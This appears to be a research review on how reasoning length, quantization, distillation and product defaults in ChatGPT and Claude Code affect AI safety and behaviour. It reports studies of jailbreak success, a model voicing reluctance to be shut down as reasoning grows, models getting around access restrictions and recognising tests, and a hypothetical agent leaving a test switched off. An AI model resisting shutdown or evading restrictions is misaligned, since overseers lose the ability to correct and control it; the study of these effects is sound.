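The models became safer as their reasoning grew longer, which is the opposite of the usual result for Qwen3. Their training may explain this, because it rewarded them for reaching safe answers through reasoning. A provider that shortened their reasoning would make them less safe, even if their weights stayed the same.

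The researchers also tested quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. It saves time because the chip has less to read for every token. Reducing the weights from 16 bits to 8 raised the smaller model's speed on the safety test from 72 to 107 tokens a second. Across both models, it lowered safety scores by 3 to 7 percent, a difference of about four answers at most. With 4-bit weights and 512 reasoning tokens, the share of safe answers fell from 40 to 10 percent, or from 24 answers to 6.

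Balaji and colleagues argue that a quantized model can make up for the loss from quantization by using its extra speed to reason for longer. Their example for the smaller model does not support this well. The 8-bit version took 19 seconds with 2,048 tokens and was slightly less safe than the unquantized version, which took 15 seconds with 1,024 tokens.

Quantization involves no further training, so it doesn't give a model new aims. The 4-bit version of L1 also did much worse on science, law-school admission and mathematics questions, regardless of reasoning length. Its unsafe answers probably reflect general damage, including a reduced ability to recognize disguised requests.

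### Safety reasoning passed to smaller models

Developers can also store safety reasoning in a smaller model. In deliberative alignment, a strong reasoning model receives a request and the relevant safety policy, then writes its reasoning and a reply. Developers discard unsafe replies, remove the policy text and train the smaller model on the remaining examples. The smaller model learns to reason about the policy without reading it on every request.

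In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) paired seven teacher models of 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights with six student models of 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Larger teachers gave safer answers but did not reliably produce safer students. The 14-billion-weight student lost 48 to 57 percent of its general ability when it learned from the smallest teacher.

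The method made students harder to attack. Jailbreaks that another model kept revising succeeded against one 7-billion-weight student 18 percent of the time, down from 68 percent. But all the students still gave some unsafe answers, often after reasoning in the style they had learned. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each request, the students answered safely more than half the time on a significant fraction of the requests that had produced an unsafe answer.

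The unsafe answers resembled what the student would have written before this training. Its token probabilities and internal activations were closer to those of the original model. The researchers therefore picked, from the eight answers, the one whose activations differed most from the original model's. Successful attacks fell by an average of 28, 31 and 35 percent on three tests, while picking an answer at random made almost no difference. After further reinforcement learning, the method still reduced successful attacks by 22 to 48 percent. It also lowered scores by about 8 percent in school mathematics and 11 percent on a test of general knowledge.

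This fits the idea that a student model can learn new reasoning while keeping its old dispositions. The resemblance doesn't prove that those dispositions caused the unsafe answers, although the success of the selection method makes this more likely. Removing unsafe answers this way requires generating eight answers for every one the user sees, so a provider trying to save run-time computation has a reason not to do it. The inherited tendency is a readiness to comply with harmful requests, and the experiment doesn't indicate that the student values compliance for its own sake.

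Distillation aimed only at skill can weaken safety more generally. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* found that simple distillation of reasoning ability made models less safe in both fast and slow modes. In *Beyond SFT*, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.35 for safety on prompts about deception, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant of the same size, scored 0.91. The two models also differ in other ways, so distillation may not account for the whole gap.

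Reasoning about safety on every request takes a lot of compute, and most requests don't need it. In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues trained small models to reason about safety only where a quick response was likely to fail. They first taught the model to reason about safety through deliberative alignment. Then they ran 10,000 disguised harmful prompts through the original model to find which kinds of attack worked. The second round of training used 1,500 of the successful prompts, answered with reasoning, and 2,750 ordinary or plainly harmful requests, answered directly.

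For Qwen2.5-1.5B, they measured how often disguised attacks succeeded and how many tokens the model used on everyday common-sense questions:

| Version | Successful attacks | Tokens per everyday question |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.8% | 29 |
| Trained to refuse directly | 23.3% | 30 |
| Standard deliberative alignment | 11.7% | 317 |
| EASE, first round only | 6.5% | 272 |
| EASE, both rounds | 6.9% | 31 |

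The last two rows are the fairest comparison because the standard version learned from a different teacher. The second round cut the tokens used on everyday questions by nearly 90 percent, while the share of attacks that succeeded rose by only 0.4 percentage points. The finished model used reasoning on 80 percent of the disguised attacks, 0.6 percent of the plainly harmful requests and none of the general test questions.

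EASE therefore uses cached dispositions for most requests, and also to decide when to reason. This worked because the researchers had looked for the weak points first. When they chose the reasoning examples at random, attacks succeeded 10.2 percent of the time. A provider that knows where its fast policy fails can make similar savings without much loss of safety, but an unfamiliar kind of attack might not trigger any reasoning.

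### When longer reasoning makes things worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason longer. They tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. In one setup, they requested different reasoning budgets, from none to 16,384 tokens for some models. In another, they let the models choose how long to reason, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by reasoning length. Longer reasoning did not lower the models' scores on standard arithmetic tests, so the team wrote new tests.

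One task mentioned an apple and an orange, added irrelevant mathematics and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent as its reasoning budget grew. When the question had five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was 70 percent on its shortest answers and 30 percent on its longest, but it showed no such drop when the researchers set the budget. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed little. Comparing a model's short and long answers gives weaker evidence than setting the budget, because confusion may cause long reasoning as well as result from it.

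Some of these errors came from cached patterns that reasoning activated. The researchers disguised simple questions as famous puzzles. For instance, they described a room in which two people probably share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models recognized the puzzle and applied its complicated solution. When irrelevant details made the puzzle harder to recognize, o3 did better.

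In another task, Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with actual grades. Without reasoning, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with study time and 0.30 with sleep. At the largest reasoning budget, the correlation with study time fell to 0.22 and the correlation with sleep rose to 0.57, although sleep had almost no relation to actual grades. The researchers then added 16 examples to the prompt, which provided evidence about these students that further reasoning couldn't, and the predictions followed study time at every budget.

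The team also gave the models 15 sets of questions about safety. One set was about being shut down and included a question on how the model felt about a plan to unplug it because a better assistant was available. As the models reasoned for longer, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off fell from 60 to 47 percent. For o3 it rose from 72 to 76 percent, and for DeepSeek R1 it stayed at about 71 or 72 percent. Sonnet 4 was the only model whose answers on this set grew consistently worse with longer reasoning. Most results on the other sets were flat or erratic.

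Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny any sense of self-preservation. With a large budget, it often described a reluctance to end, while questioning whether the reluctance was real. The quick denial reads like a stock answer and could be a cached disposition. If so, the low budget hid expressions of self-preservation instead of producing them. The model also usually said it preferred to continue so that it could keep helping users, which would make survival a means to that end. A choice between two printed answers also doesn't show what the model would do to avoid being shut down. Finally, the prompts' wording varied with the budget, from "don't think" to "ultrathink", which may have influenced the answers.

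### Outcome devaluation

The safety experiments measure whether behavior gets better or worse, but they provide little evidence about its cause. A model may give a harmful answer because it didn't understand the request, and a stated wish to survive may be a pattern learned from human writing. An experimenter has to remove a goal to find out whether a system keeps pursuing the means to it.

Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation, and it is behind the earlier finding that well-practiced rats keep working for food they no longer want. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then made some rats ill after eating the earned pellets and others ill after eating the free ones. When they let the rats press the lever again, this time without giving them food, the rats that had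 learned to dislike the earned pellets pressed less than the others.

No pellets came out in the test, so the rats couldn't learn by tasting them that pressing was now pointless. To press less, they had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. This distinguishes a goal-directed action, chosen for its expected outcome, from a habit, which a familiar cue triggers whatever the outcome is now worth. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points out that the same action can come from either kind of control or from both, so ordinary behavior doesn't reveal which is at work.

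*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes a version for language-model agents. The experimenter first trains an agent by rewarding an action, then either sets the reward to zero in a separate phase, without announcing it, or tells the agent that the outcome is worthless. The paper warns that such tasks are simple enough for an agent to solve in many ways.

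### The nearest published tests

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) came close to this design in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*. They trained seven small models on recordings of successful work in a simulated household, a simulated science laboratory and an online shop. They then tested the models in situations where they had changed only the task, so that the recorded next action was wrong. For example, if the recording showed the agent choosing a blue product, the new task might ask for a red one.

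The models took the old action more often as training went on. Between training steps 20 and 800, the rate in the household tasks rose from 3.5 to 14.3 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 14.0 to 55.0 percent for Ministral-8B. The rate rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and setting. Training also reduced the models' attention to the task description and increased their attention to the current situation.

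Liu and colleagues trained a model on examples that restated the task before each action, but this didn't solve the problem. In one test, the model correctly wrote that two cellphones belonged in the safe, then put the one it was holding in a drawer. A different training method, which penalized the model for losing sensitivity to changes in the task, reduced the errors and raised Qwen3-8B's average success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5 to 47.6 percent.

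In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the task with the meaningless text "xxxx" and let the model ask what the task was. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, running at high effort, acted anyway in 81 percent of its responses in the household setting. It almost always acted when its previous steps suggested an obvious next one, but did so in only 29 percent of responses when they left the choice open. Qwen3-32B asked for the task 8.1 percent of the time with thinking on and 4.1 percent with it off. The instructions and software also differed between those two runs, so reasoning may not explain the difference.

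Training a model to reason may strengthen its immediate tendencies. *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (2026) compared the action a model chose straight from the prompt with the one it chose after reasoning. Training on written reasoning improved the immediate choices, and later versions of the model were harder to sway with reasoning that pointed to a different action. A model's immediate choice can therefore gain influence over its final action even if its reasoning gets no shorter.

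Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool for answering questions and, in some runs, made it return only irrelevant text. On a separate copy of the conversation, they asked the agent whether each result was useful. The agents called the failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents switched from searching to answering on at most 7 percent of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and switched to answering on only one. When the researchers made it answer, it got 114 right.

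This looks like the miser's position, since the agent could report that the means no longer served its purpose. More reasoning didn't fix it. A reasoning mode could make agents stop earlier, but they did so whether or not the results were useless. When the researchers told three small models how many actions they had, the models mostly kept searching until the last action. Doubling the limit from 8 to 16 moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Only Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop partly on the evidence without being prompted to.

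The agents may not have valued searching for its own sake. The basic instructions didn't mention a limit, so another search may have seemed to have no downside. When a working backup tool was available, two of the Qwen3 models switched to it after the first useless result, which would be odd if they valued using the original tool. Agents can also persist simply because they copy their earlier actions. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that 31 percent of small agents' failed actions exactly repeated an action that had already failed in the same attempt. Telling the model not to repeat itself didn't help, and quoting the failed action in the warning made the model more likely to repeat it.

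Pursuing an instrumental aim can also change how an agent describes its goal. *Technical Report* (2025) studied goal drift by having language models manage a simulated investment portfolio with an assigned goal and a competing one, such as limiting emissions and maximizing profit. In one setting, the agent first spent a period on an instrumental aim. The longer this period lasted, the more the agent's final stated goal differed from the assigned one, usually by mixing in the instrumental aim. The agent's weights didn't change during the simulation, so the drift came from its recent history, not from a disposition created by training. The result does show that an aim can persist after the instructions for it end, so a devaluation test would have to start each trial with a fresh conversation.

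### A devaluation test at several levels of effort

No published experiment seems to train a model to use a means to an end, clearly remove the reason for using it, and systematically vary how much the model reasons. Such an experiment could use an agent that runs errands in a simulated town. During training, the agent sorts parcels to earn vouchers and exchanges them for medicine that its user needs. In the test, a notice says that the pharmacy no longer accepts vouchers and that the medicine is free. The agent can go straight to the pharmacy or sort parcels first.

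The experimenter would run the test at several effort settings, with the same notice and no new rewards, and record everything the agent writes before it acts. A second group of trials would leave the vouchers valid. If s is the share of trials in which the agent sorts parcels, its sensitivity to the change is

D = s(vouchers valid) − s(vouchers worthless)

Suppose the agent sorts parcels in 90 percent of trials at either effort level when vouchers are valid. Once the vouchers are worthless, it sorts in 5 percent of trials at high effort and 60 percent at low effort. D would then be 85 percentage points at high effort and 30 at low effort, which would be direct evidence that less reasoning increases reliance on a cached disposition. The experimenter would also have to ask the agent, on a separate copy of the conversation, whether the vouchers are still worth anything. If it answers wrongly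 at low effort, its sorting would reflect a failure to understand the notice.

A low D still wouldn't distinguish a habit from a value, because Adams and Dickinson's test does not separate them. Another trial could help by giving the agent a way to get the worthless vouchers that is unlike anything in its training and delays the medicine. A habit would give the agent little reason to take this detour, because habits depend on familiar cues, whereas an agent that values vouchers for themselves would have a reason to take it.

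| What drives the agent | Sorts parcels at low effort | Sorts parcels at high effort | Takes the new detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the medicine | No | No | No |
| A habit that reasoning corrects | Yes | No | No |
| A habit that reasoning does not correct | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vouchers valued for themselves | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These predictions apply to clear cases. An agent could value both medicine and vouchers, or take the detour because it suspects the notice is mistaken. Repeating the test with different goods, rewards and explanations would make it less likely that such exceptions account for the results.

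To find out whether serving costs create the problem, the experimenter would also have to vary the training. One copy of the model could learn the errands with no limit on its reasoning, another with a penalty on every token, and a third by distillation from the first. If all three sorted parcels equally often at the same reasoning effort, the penalty and distillation would have added nothing to the habit. If only the penalized copy sorted parcels, that would support Hubinger and colleagues' argument that a time penalty during training favors models that pursue proxies as ends in themselves.

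## Product records: what ChatGPT and Claude Code set as the default

Researchers can test a model at any reasoning budget, but most users get the product's default. OpenAI has changed the default in ChatGPT, its assistant for the general public, and Anthropic has changed it in Claude Code, its agent for writing software. Both products are very popular, and both companies published dated notes about the changes. Users could still choose more reasoning, so the changes come close to natural experiments on the effect of a default. They aren't clean experiments, because the companies often changed models or features at about the same time.

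### The ChatGPT router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 and made it the default for everyone with an account. The *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe it as "a single auto-switching system". A program called a router examined each request and sent it either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasoned first. Fortune (2025) reported that the router worked behind the scenes and was meant to switch to deeper reasoning when needed. Five days after the launch, OpenAI let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, but expected most of them to want Auto.

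Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon gave figures for the effect, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Use of reasoning models rose from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan. The more than sevenfold rise among free users suggests that very few people will select reasoning themselves, but many will use it if the software selects it for them. Curiosity about a new model may explain some of the rise.

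Adding reasoning to even a small share of requests can be expensive. Suppose a service answers a billion requests a day, and its router assigns 3,000 reasoning tokens each to an additional 6 percent of them. At the illustrative price of 2 cents per request used earlier, this costs $1.2 million a day. The average delay across all requests grows by less than two seconds, but each of the 60 million affected requests takes half a minute longer.

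### Why OpenAI withdrew the router

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, a low-cost plan. After that, their requests went to GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI wrote that the change was "to maximize choice".

Wired found other reasons, which The Decoder summarized. A person familiar with the matter said the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer a hard question. OpenAI told Wired that, judging by user feedback, free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat. The Decoder also pointed to the cost of sending more requests to expensive models when OpenAI was already losing a lot of money. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* describes the change as a way to save money that depends on many free users not checking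 which model they have.

The claim about daily users comes from a single unnamed source, though OpenAI's statement about user feedback is consistent with it. Cost, delay and the wish to keep users all favored the same decision, so it's unclear from this episode how much each one mattered. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements on the Free and Go plans, which gave it another reason to want frequent visits, because advertising income depends more on how often people return than on how long the model reasons.

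OpenAI's notes don't include a figure for how much free users used reasoning after the withdrawal. If people went back to their earlier habits, the use Altman reported would have fallen by at least six-sevenths. In June 2026, OpenAI called GPT-5.5 Instant, the default at the time, its most-used model in ChatGPT. An "Instant" model can still reason before answering, however. OpenAI announced in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 Instant would reason lightly about harder questions.

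### From a reasoning model to a trained response

The router had also been sending conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI began sending these conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead, so that people would get a reply sooner. It had updated the fast model with guidance from mental health experts, and according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the model now handled these conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. When OpenAI withdrew the router from free users two months later, it justified the loss of this safeguard by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better scores on safety tests.

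Here OpenAI replaced run-time reasoning with a response it had trained into a fast model. That response is a cached disposition, but it serves a purpose OpenAI chose, and nothing suggests that the model values the disposition as an end. OpenAI's tests found that the fast model does equally well, which may be true in the cases they cover. The risk is that the fast model will miss signs of distress that neither the training nor the tests included. A reasoning model might work out what such signs mean, or it might miss them too.

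### Shorter thinking for paying users

OpenAI also reduced the default reasoning for people who had chosen a reasoning model. In September 2025 it gave paying users a control for thinking time. Plus subscribers had been using the level now called Extended, but the new default was the shorter Standard. OpenAI said it did this because some users found the answers slow. Users could still select Extended, and ChatGPT would remember the choice.

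On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened Standard again, along with the still briefer Light level, because it had "observed users prefer faster responses". It also shortened Extended by mistake and did not restore it until February 4. For those 25 days, people who had asked for more reasoning got less of it under the same label, so the label was not a reliable guide to how much reasoning they received. OpenAI made another small cut to Standard on February 3.

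Automatic switching lasted longer on the paid plans. OpenAI ended it for two personal plans, Plus and the more expensive Pro, on September 14, 2026, except when ChatGPT switches for safety reasons. ChatGPT Business kept a setting that lets the system add thinking to an Instant answer. Users on personal plans who want more reasoning now generally have to ask for it.

Other changes reduced delay without necessarily reducing reasoning. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Fast answers for common factual questions, such as which football team has won the most Super Bowls. ChatGPT uses the feature when it "has a high-confidence answer ready" and the question doesn't call for a personal reply. Users can turn it off. The feature relies on preparation, but giving a ready answer to a factual question doesn't involve pursuing an aim.

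GPT-6, which reached the main chat in October 2026, can start answering while it continues to think or use tools. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) reports in *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Instant starts answering questions that need a web search 44 percent sooner, on average, than its predecessor. The model can still reason for as long as before, but when it starts early, it writes the opening of its answer before it finishes reasoning. If that opening commits the model to a conclusion, the later reasoning may come too late to affect what the user reads first.

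### The plans in autumn 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for Free and Go. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes Luna as the fastest and cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family. Free users also gained a Think button for harder questions, which gives Luna more time but does not switch to the larger model, Sol. In October, *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (Moon, 2026) reported that GPT-6 would reach every plan. Paying users got GPT-6 Sol from October 7, while Free and Go users got GPT-6 Luna from October 8.

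These were the options in the main chat after that change:

| Plan | Quick answers | Additional thinking | Strongest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Luna | Luna, with the Think button | Luna, with the Think button |
| Plus | GPT-6 Sol | Sol at Medium or High | Sol at High |
| Pro, Business and Enterprise | GPT-6 Sol | Sol at Medium, High or Extra High | GPT-6 Astra, at the Pro level |

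Free users had GPT-6 Luna in late October, according to the dated release notes and the news reports, although OpenAI's guide to the models still listed GPT-5.6 Luna. Plus subscribers could also use Astra, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, in two separate parts of ChatGPT, Work (an agent for long tasks) and Codex (for software). Even the $200 Pro plan had a weekly limit on Astra in the main chat, after which subscribers got GPT-5.6 at Medium.

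The differences between ChatGPT's plans grew in November. *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) reported that ChatGPT had received a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for conversation. According to *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (Schock, 2026), Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users got the new version, while Free and Go users stayed on the older model and OpenAI didn't say when they would get the new one.

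These decisions affect hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI reported 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), published in August. Another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *一觉醒来，面向12亿用户GPT-6直接免费，OpenAI成“豆包”了* (2026), put OpenAI's users at 1.2 billion in October, in line with the weekly total OpenAI announced in late September. According to The Decoder, hundreds of millions of people lost the router in December. Among 500 million users, each percentage point in the share who use reasoning is 5 million people.

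Free users therefore get a smaller model than the best one available, and it reasons less unless they press a button. Judging by the router's figures, few people will press it. The Decoder made a similar point about the new thinking slider for paying users, noting that people had largely ignored the earlier menu of models.

It is less clear how much quality free users lose by getting the smaller model. In OpenAI's own test on financial, medical and legal questions, GPT-5.6 Luna gave 62 percent fewer answers with at least one factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant, the old default, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave 68 percent fewer. By this measure, free users gained much more from the new generation than they lost by getting Luna instead of Sol. The questions required accurate detail, and the gap between the two models might have been wider in a test of long planning.

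OpenAI also used the cheaper model to remove the limit on free text chats. Until then, users who reached the limit on GPT-5.5 Instant got a mini version. Heavy users might therefore get a better model than before later in the day, along with the Think button. Cheaper serving can increase total reasoning on free plans even while the default amount per request stays low.

A cheaper default can also use more reasoning. In late October, OpenAI announced that for some Plus and Pro users, one of the standard presets in Work might switch from GPT-6.1 Sol at Light to GPT-6.1 Terra at Medium. In the GPT-5.6 family, Terra was the middle model, which balanced capability against speed and cost. If it has the same place in the newer family, any users who were switched got a cheaper model with a higher reasoning setting. Roberts and colleagues found that this kind of exchange could be worthwhile when the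 smaller model can use more computation at run time.

### Claude Code's lower default

Claude Code moved in the opposite direction after an attempt to save time failed. Anthropic set the default effort to high when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in the product in February 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says some users then complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and that it used many tokens. On March 4, the company lowered the default to medium for Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6. In its internal tests, medium effort had led to slightly lower intelligence but much less delay on most tasks. The lower setting also let subscribers do more work before reaching their usage limits.

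Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic responded by making the effort setting easier to find, adding startup notices and an effort selector in the interface, and bringing back "ultrathink", a keyword for requesting more thought. Most users stayed at medium anyway. On April 7, after more complaints, Anthropic restored the high default it had lowered 34 days earlier and called the March decision "the wrong tradeoff". When Opus 4.7 arrived nine days later, its default was even higher.

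A default can have a large effect even when everyone is free to change it. Suppose 90 percent of users keep whatever default they are given, while the rest always choose high. If a task takes 2,000 reasoning tokens at high effort and 1,000 at medium, lowering the default from high to medium cuts average use from 2,000 tokens to 1,100, or by 45 percent. Anthropic didn't publish the real numbers, and it isn't clear why most people stayed at medium. Some may have liked the speed, and others may have ignored the notices or not connected poor results with the setting.

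The complaints don't measure the effect of lower effort precisely, because Anthropic introduced a fault on March 26 that also made Claude Code worse. The complaints began in early March, so the fault can't explain all of them. But it was active for the 12 days before Anthropic restored the default, and it may have caused some of the complaints that led to that decision.

### An agent that lost its reasons

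The fault came from another attempt to save time and money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation record, so that on later turns the model can see why it made an edit or used a tool. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software had to process the whole record again. Anthropic wanted to shorten the record by deleting the older reasoning once, when the user returned. Because of a programming error, the software kept deleting reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block of it.

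The agent kept working, but "increasingly without memory of why" it had chosen its actions, in Anthropic's words. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Suppose an agent switches off a test for a few minutes to isolate a problem. If the software then deletes the agent's reasoning, the agent can see that the test is off but has no record of its plan to switch it back on. It may then leave the test off or treat the change as part of the design.

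In such a case, a means would outlast the reason for it because the reason was missing from the record, not because the agent had come to value the means. The weights were the same throughout, and the problem ended when Anthropic fixed the software on April 10. The episode is therefore evidence that an agent can depend on its earlier reasoning to keep its actions connected to their purpose, not that training had turned an instrumental aim into an end.

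The bug did not reliably save money, because deleting reasoning at every turn changed the record and kept prompt caching from working. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and finding the cause took more than a week.

A third change, on April 16, limited the length of the text the model wrote for users. Anthropic instructed it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail. Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, and Anthropic wanted to restrain it. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. Anthropic later tested the effect of individual instructions on a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company removed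 the limits on April 20.

These limits applied to visible text, not to the reasoning section. But a model can also reason in its visible text, as the Instruct models that Marie examined did. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.7's longer output makes it "smarter on hard problems". The limits may therefore have cut useful work along with the padding. They may also have done harm only in combination with other changes to the instructions, which Anthropic considered part of the cause. The 3 percent drop on one evaluation was small, but earlier tests had not detected it.

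### The suspicion of a shortage

Anthropic made three changes in six weeks, all intended to save time or tokens, which could suggest that it was short of computing power and was quietly giving its customers less. The company wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models", and said that its API, which gives developers direct access to the models, was unaffected. The record partly supports this denial. Anthropic announced and explained the lower effort setting inside the product, and the repeated deletion of reasoning increased the computation that some sessions needed.

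But the denial is about intent and doesn't settle whether capacity was tight. Anthropic chose less reasoning as the default and said one benefit was that users' allowances would last longer. Because those allowances limit computation, its cost played some part in the decision even if there was no shortage, though the company gave delay as the main reason.

The API was unaffected, so the same Claude models were available at the same time with different instructions and default settings. In March, a developer using Opus 4.6 through the API could keep high effort, while a Claude Code user who changed nothing got medium. Their experiences would have differed even though Anthropic had not changed the weights.

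### Why the two groups of users pushed in opposite directions

OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users less reasoning after they apparently visited less when answers took longer, while Anthropic gave Claude Code users more after they complained that answers had gotten worse. How much harm an error does may explain much of the difference. As in the earlier worked example, reasoning is worthwhile for much less serious errors when nobody is waiting for the answer. A programmer can often do something else while an agent works, and a bad edit may take an hour to find. Someone who asks a chatbot for a dinner recipe is usually waiting and loses little if the recipe is mediocre.

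The two companies also learned what their users preferred in different ways. OpenAI could measure how often people returned, including the millions who never write to the company. Anthropic responded largely to people who complained, and they may have cared more about difficult work than the majority who left the setting at medium. If Anthropic had gone by how many people changed the setting, it might have kept the lower default.

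Professionals don't always want more reasoning, either. Anthropic lowered the default to medium in the first place because programmers had complained about delay. Its later model Claude Opus 5.5 also defaults to medium, but it may not reason less than its predecessor, since the same level can mean different amounts of reasoning in different models. OpenAI gives the same warning about thinking times in ChatGPT.

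### Differences in conduct between default models

The product records support the claim that cost and delay reduce the amount of reasoning many users get. They provide much less evidence about what a model relies on when it has less time to reason. A Claude Code user who found the agent less intelligent at medium effort could have been seeing old habits, missed steps or ordinary mistakes. Neither company's notes compare a model's aims at different default settings.

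Comparing the free and paid models doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in other ways. 华尔街见闻 reports results from OpenAI's October safety report on the two GPT-6 models. In a test of whether a model would get around restrictions on its access, Luna, the smaller model that free users get, did so in 15.9 percent of cases and Sol in 28 percent. In a test of whether a model avoids making teenagers emotionally dependent on it, the free model's score fell from 0.927 with GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.734 with GPT-6 Luna. Free users got this change through a new model, although their plan stayed the same and no one decided to reduce the model's thinking.

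OpenAI warned that the models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so the results on access restrictions may not match ordinary use. ChatGPT's paid plans offer a better comparison because, since August 2026, one model has supplied both the Instant answers and the deeper thinking levels for Plus and Pro users. A researcher could give that model the same devaluation test at each level. Most of what OpenAI has published about these defaults is error rates and user numbers, which can't provide the evidence that such a test would.

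## Market data: falling prices and the growing use of reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic changed their defaults while the price of computation was falling fast. Cheaper computation may lead people to buy more reasoning, in which case serving costs would matter less and less. Economists call this increase in use the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the nineteenth century that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) applied the idea to AI in April, reporting that use was growing faster than costs were falling, so total spending kept rising.

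Buyers have good reason to spend their savings on reasoning. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning have gained 6 points a year.

In the strict form of the paradox, use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. If the price of a token halves and customers buy three times as many, they spend 50 percent more. If they buy only 20 percent more tokens, they spend 40 percent less. Customers use more computation in both cases, so the number of tokens is more direct evidence than spending for assessing the first of the three claims, that cost and delay cut run-time reasoning.

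### Reasoning models on OpenRouter

OpenRouter gives developers access to more than 300 models from over 60 providers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), by a team from OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analyzed OpenRouter's records of more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from the 13 months to November 2025. The team could see the model, time and token count for each request, but not the text.

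Reasoning models' share of all tokens rose from a negligible level at the start of 2025 to more than half by November. The average output per request also rose, from about 150 tokens to 400, and Aubakirova and colleagues attribute most of the increase to reasoning. Despite any cost pressure, the customers in this data were getting more run-time reasoning than a year earlier.

The "more than half" figure overstates the increase in reasoning because it includes every token a reasoning model reads or writes, whether or not the token is part of any reasoning. The average prompt had grown to over 6,000 tokens, and about 94 percent of all tokens were input. A reasoning model that reads 20,000 tokens of code and replies without reasoning still adds over 20,000 tokens to the total for reasoning models. Prompts of that length are routine in programming, which grew from 11 percent of tokens to more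 than 50 percent during 2025.

The average output gives a better idea of how much the models reasoned. It was 400 tokens, including the visible answer, so the average request got fewer than 400 reasoning tokens. No more than 13 percent of requests can have had 3,000 or more, the amount in the earlier worked examples, because otherwise the average output would have exceeded 400 tokens. The reasoning model with the most traffic was xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, which rose partly because of its competitive price. Many developers apparently wanted reasoning that was fast and cheap.

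The records also leave out many of the people most likely to get a fast policy. OpenRouter's customers are largely developers, and its data doesn't include people using the ChatGPT app, companies' private systems, or models running on their owners' machines. Among models with public weights, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share on OpenRouter, but Aubakirova and colleagues note that people often run such small models themselves, so their total use may have grown.

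The use of reasoning can also grow while the gap widens between what users get and what they could get. Suppose the served configuration goes from 150 tokens per request to 400, while the best available configuration goes from 1,000 to 10,000. Users then get nearly three times as much run-time computation as before, but their share of what the provider could give them falls from 15 percent to 4 percent. The OpenRouter figures are therefore evidence that reasoning is not disappearing from AI services, but they don't show whether cost keeps it below the level that would be worthwhile.

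### How customers respond to lower prices

Aubakirova and colleagues compared each model's price with its use and found almost no relationship. Models priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. If a model's own customers responded as weakly to a price cut, halving its price would raise its use by 3 to 5 percent, and customers would keep most of the savings instead of spending them on more use.

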